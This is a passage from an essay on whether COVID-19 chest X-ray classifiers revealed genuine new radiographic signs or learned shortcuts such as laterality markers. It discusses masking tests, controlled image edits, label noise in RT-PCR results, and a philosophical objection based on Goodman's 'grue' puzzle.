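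The data from Vila Nova de Gaia include a test on early infections, where a hidden sign would be most valuable. On images from the emergency department's scanner, the radiologists had a significantly higher AUC than the network trained on radiologists' labels (p = 0.040). The network did better on one type of scanner used for inpatients and intensive care (p = 0.042). Neither p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons. This is also not a fair test for a hidden sign, because the training labels counted infected patients with clear-looking lungs as normal and so taught the network to ignore the patients in whom such a sign would matter.

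A classifier that relies on the lungs should lose accuracy when they are hidden, but COVID-19 benchmarks did badly on this test. The version of COVID-Net that Sadre and colleagues retrained was as accurate without the lungs as with the full image. A network that does fail once the lungs are hidden may still be using a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts when it masked parts of chest radiographs, but the same approach revealed none for glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Its explanation is that a network can concentrate on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there. Scanner noise inside the lungs would be one such feature.

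**Controlled edits.** An edit can show that the network uses a feature, but not that the feature belongs to the disease. Swapping the laterality markers also changed predictions, though the markers are not signs of disease. Edits do provide a named candidate for researchers to look for in other patients. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to radiographs without findings and measures how predictions change. When it added oedema (excess fluid in the lungs), the rank of one network's pneumonia score among all scores rose by a median of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Likewise, if adding a new feature raises a COVID-19 score, that might mean only that the network responds to anything that makes the lungs paler.

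Later tissue or laboratory findings would be the strongest evidence for a new sign. Researchers could take infected patients whose first radiographs look clear to radiologists, and compare those with high network scores to those with low ones. If the feature behind the scores is early lung damage, more of the high scorers should show opacities on a CT scan that day or on a radiograph a week later. The comparison would have to match patients for age, severity, scanner and ward, because otherwise the score might only identify people who were likely to get worse anyway. Examining lung tissue from patients who died could then show what the feature corresponds to.

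Agreement with the original RT-PCR result can't take the place of this check, since that result supplied the training label. It is also an imperfect measure of infection. By the same reasoning as before, if a tenth of the patients with a negative test were in fact infected, even a perfect detector of infection would have an AUC of only 0.95 against the test. (Negatives from before the pandemic don't have this problem.)

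In the three COVID-19 studies discussed here, no classifier has yielded a confirmed new radiographic sign. Kuo and colleagues and Pedrosa and colleagues name no new sign, and Wang and colleagues only suggested that COVID-Net might lead doctors to one. A confirmation could exist elsewhere in the literature, which already included more than 2,000 papers by October 2020.

### Whether a shortcut is an error at all

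One could object to the distinction between signs and shortcuts itself. In Geirhos and colleagues' example, a network sorted stars and moons by position. That regularity was real, and it was the wrong one only because of the researchers' unstated purpose. Similarly, a marker that appears only on images of infected patients is a reliable guide to infection in that dataset, and nothing in the data makes an opacity a better answer.

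Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects features that people can't interpret to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the observations which description to extend to the next emerald. The COVID-19 training sets posed a similar problem because "has COVID-19" and "comes from this collection" fitted the images equally well, and only images from another hospital would distinguish the two descriptions.

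Buckner argues that some of these inscrutable features may be real but detectable only by an "alien" kind of perception, while others may be artefacts of deep learning. Both kinds can be useful for prediction, so predictive success doesn't show which kind a feature is. His examples of artefacts are lens flares, the streaks that bright light leaves in a photograph, and the Gibbs phenomenon, a ripple that appears beside a sharp edge when software rebuilds a signal from a limited number of waves. The ripple helps locate the edge, but a scientist would be wrong to attribute it to the object itself. Buckner concludes that researchers need a systematic theory of artefacts for neural networks.

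The objection is right about prediction, since someone who only wants to sort images within the original collections has no reason to complain about a laterality marker. But calling the marker a new medical sign is a claim about patients. It implies that the marker comes from the disease and would still be there if another hospital took the image. That is false whatever anyone's purpose is, because a radiographer put the marker there and can replace it without changing anything in the patient's lungs.

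Researchers choose a question to suit their purpose, but they still need the right data to answer it. To find out how much illness and posture each raise the diaphragm, for example, they would need radiographs of sick patients standing upright and of healthy people lying in bed.
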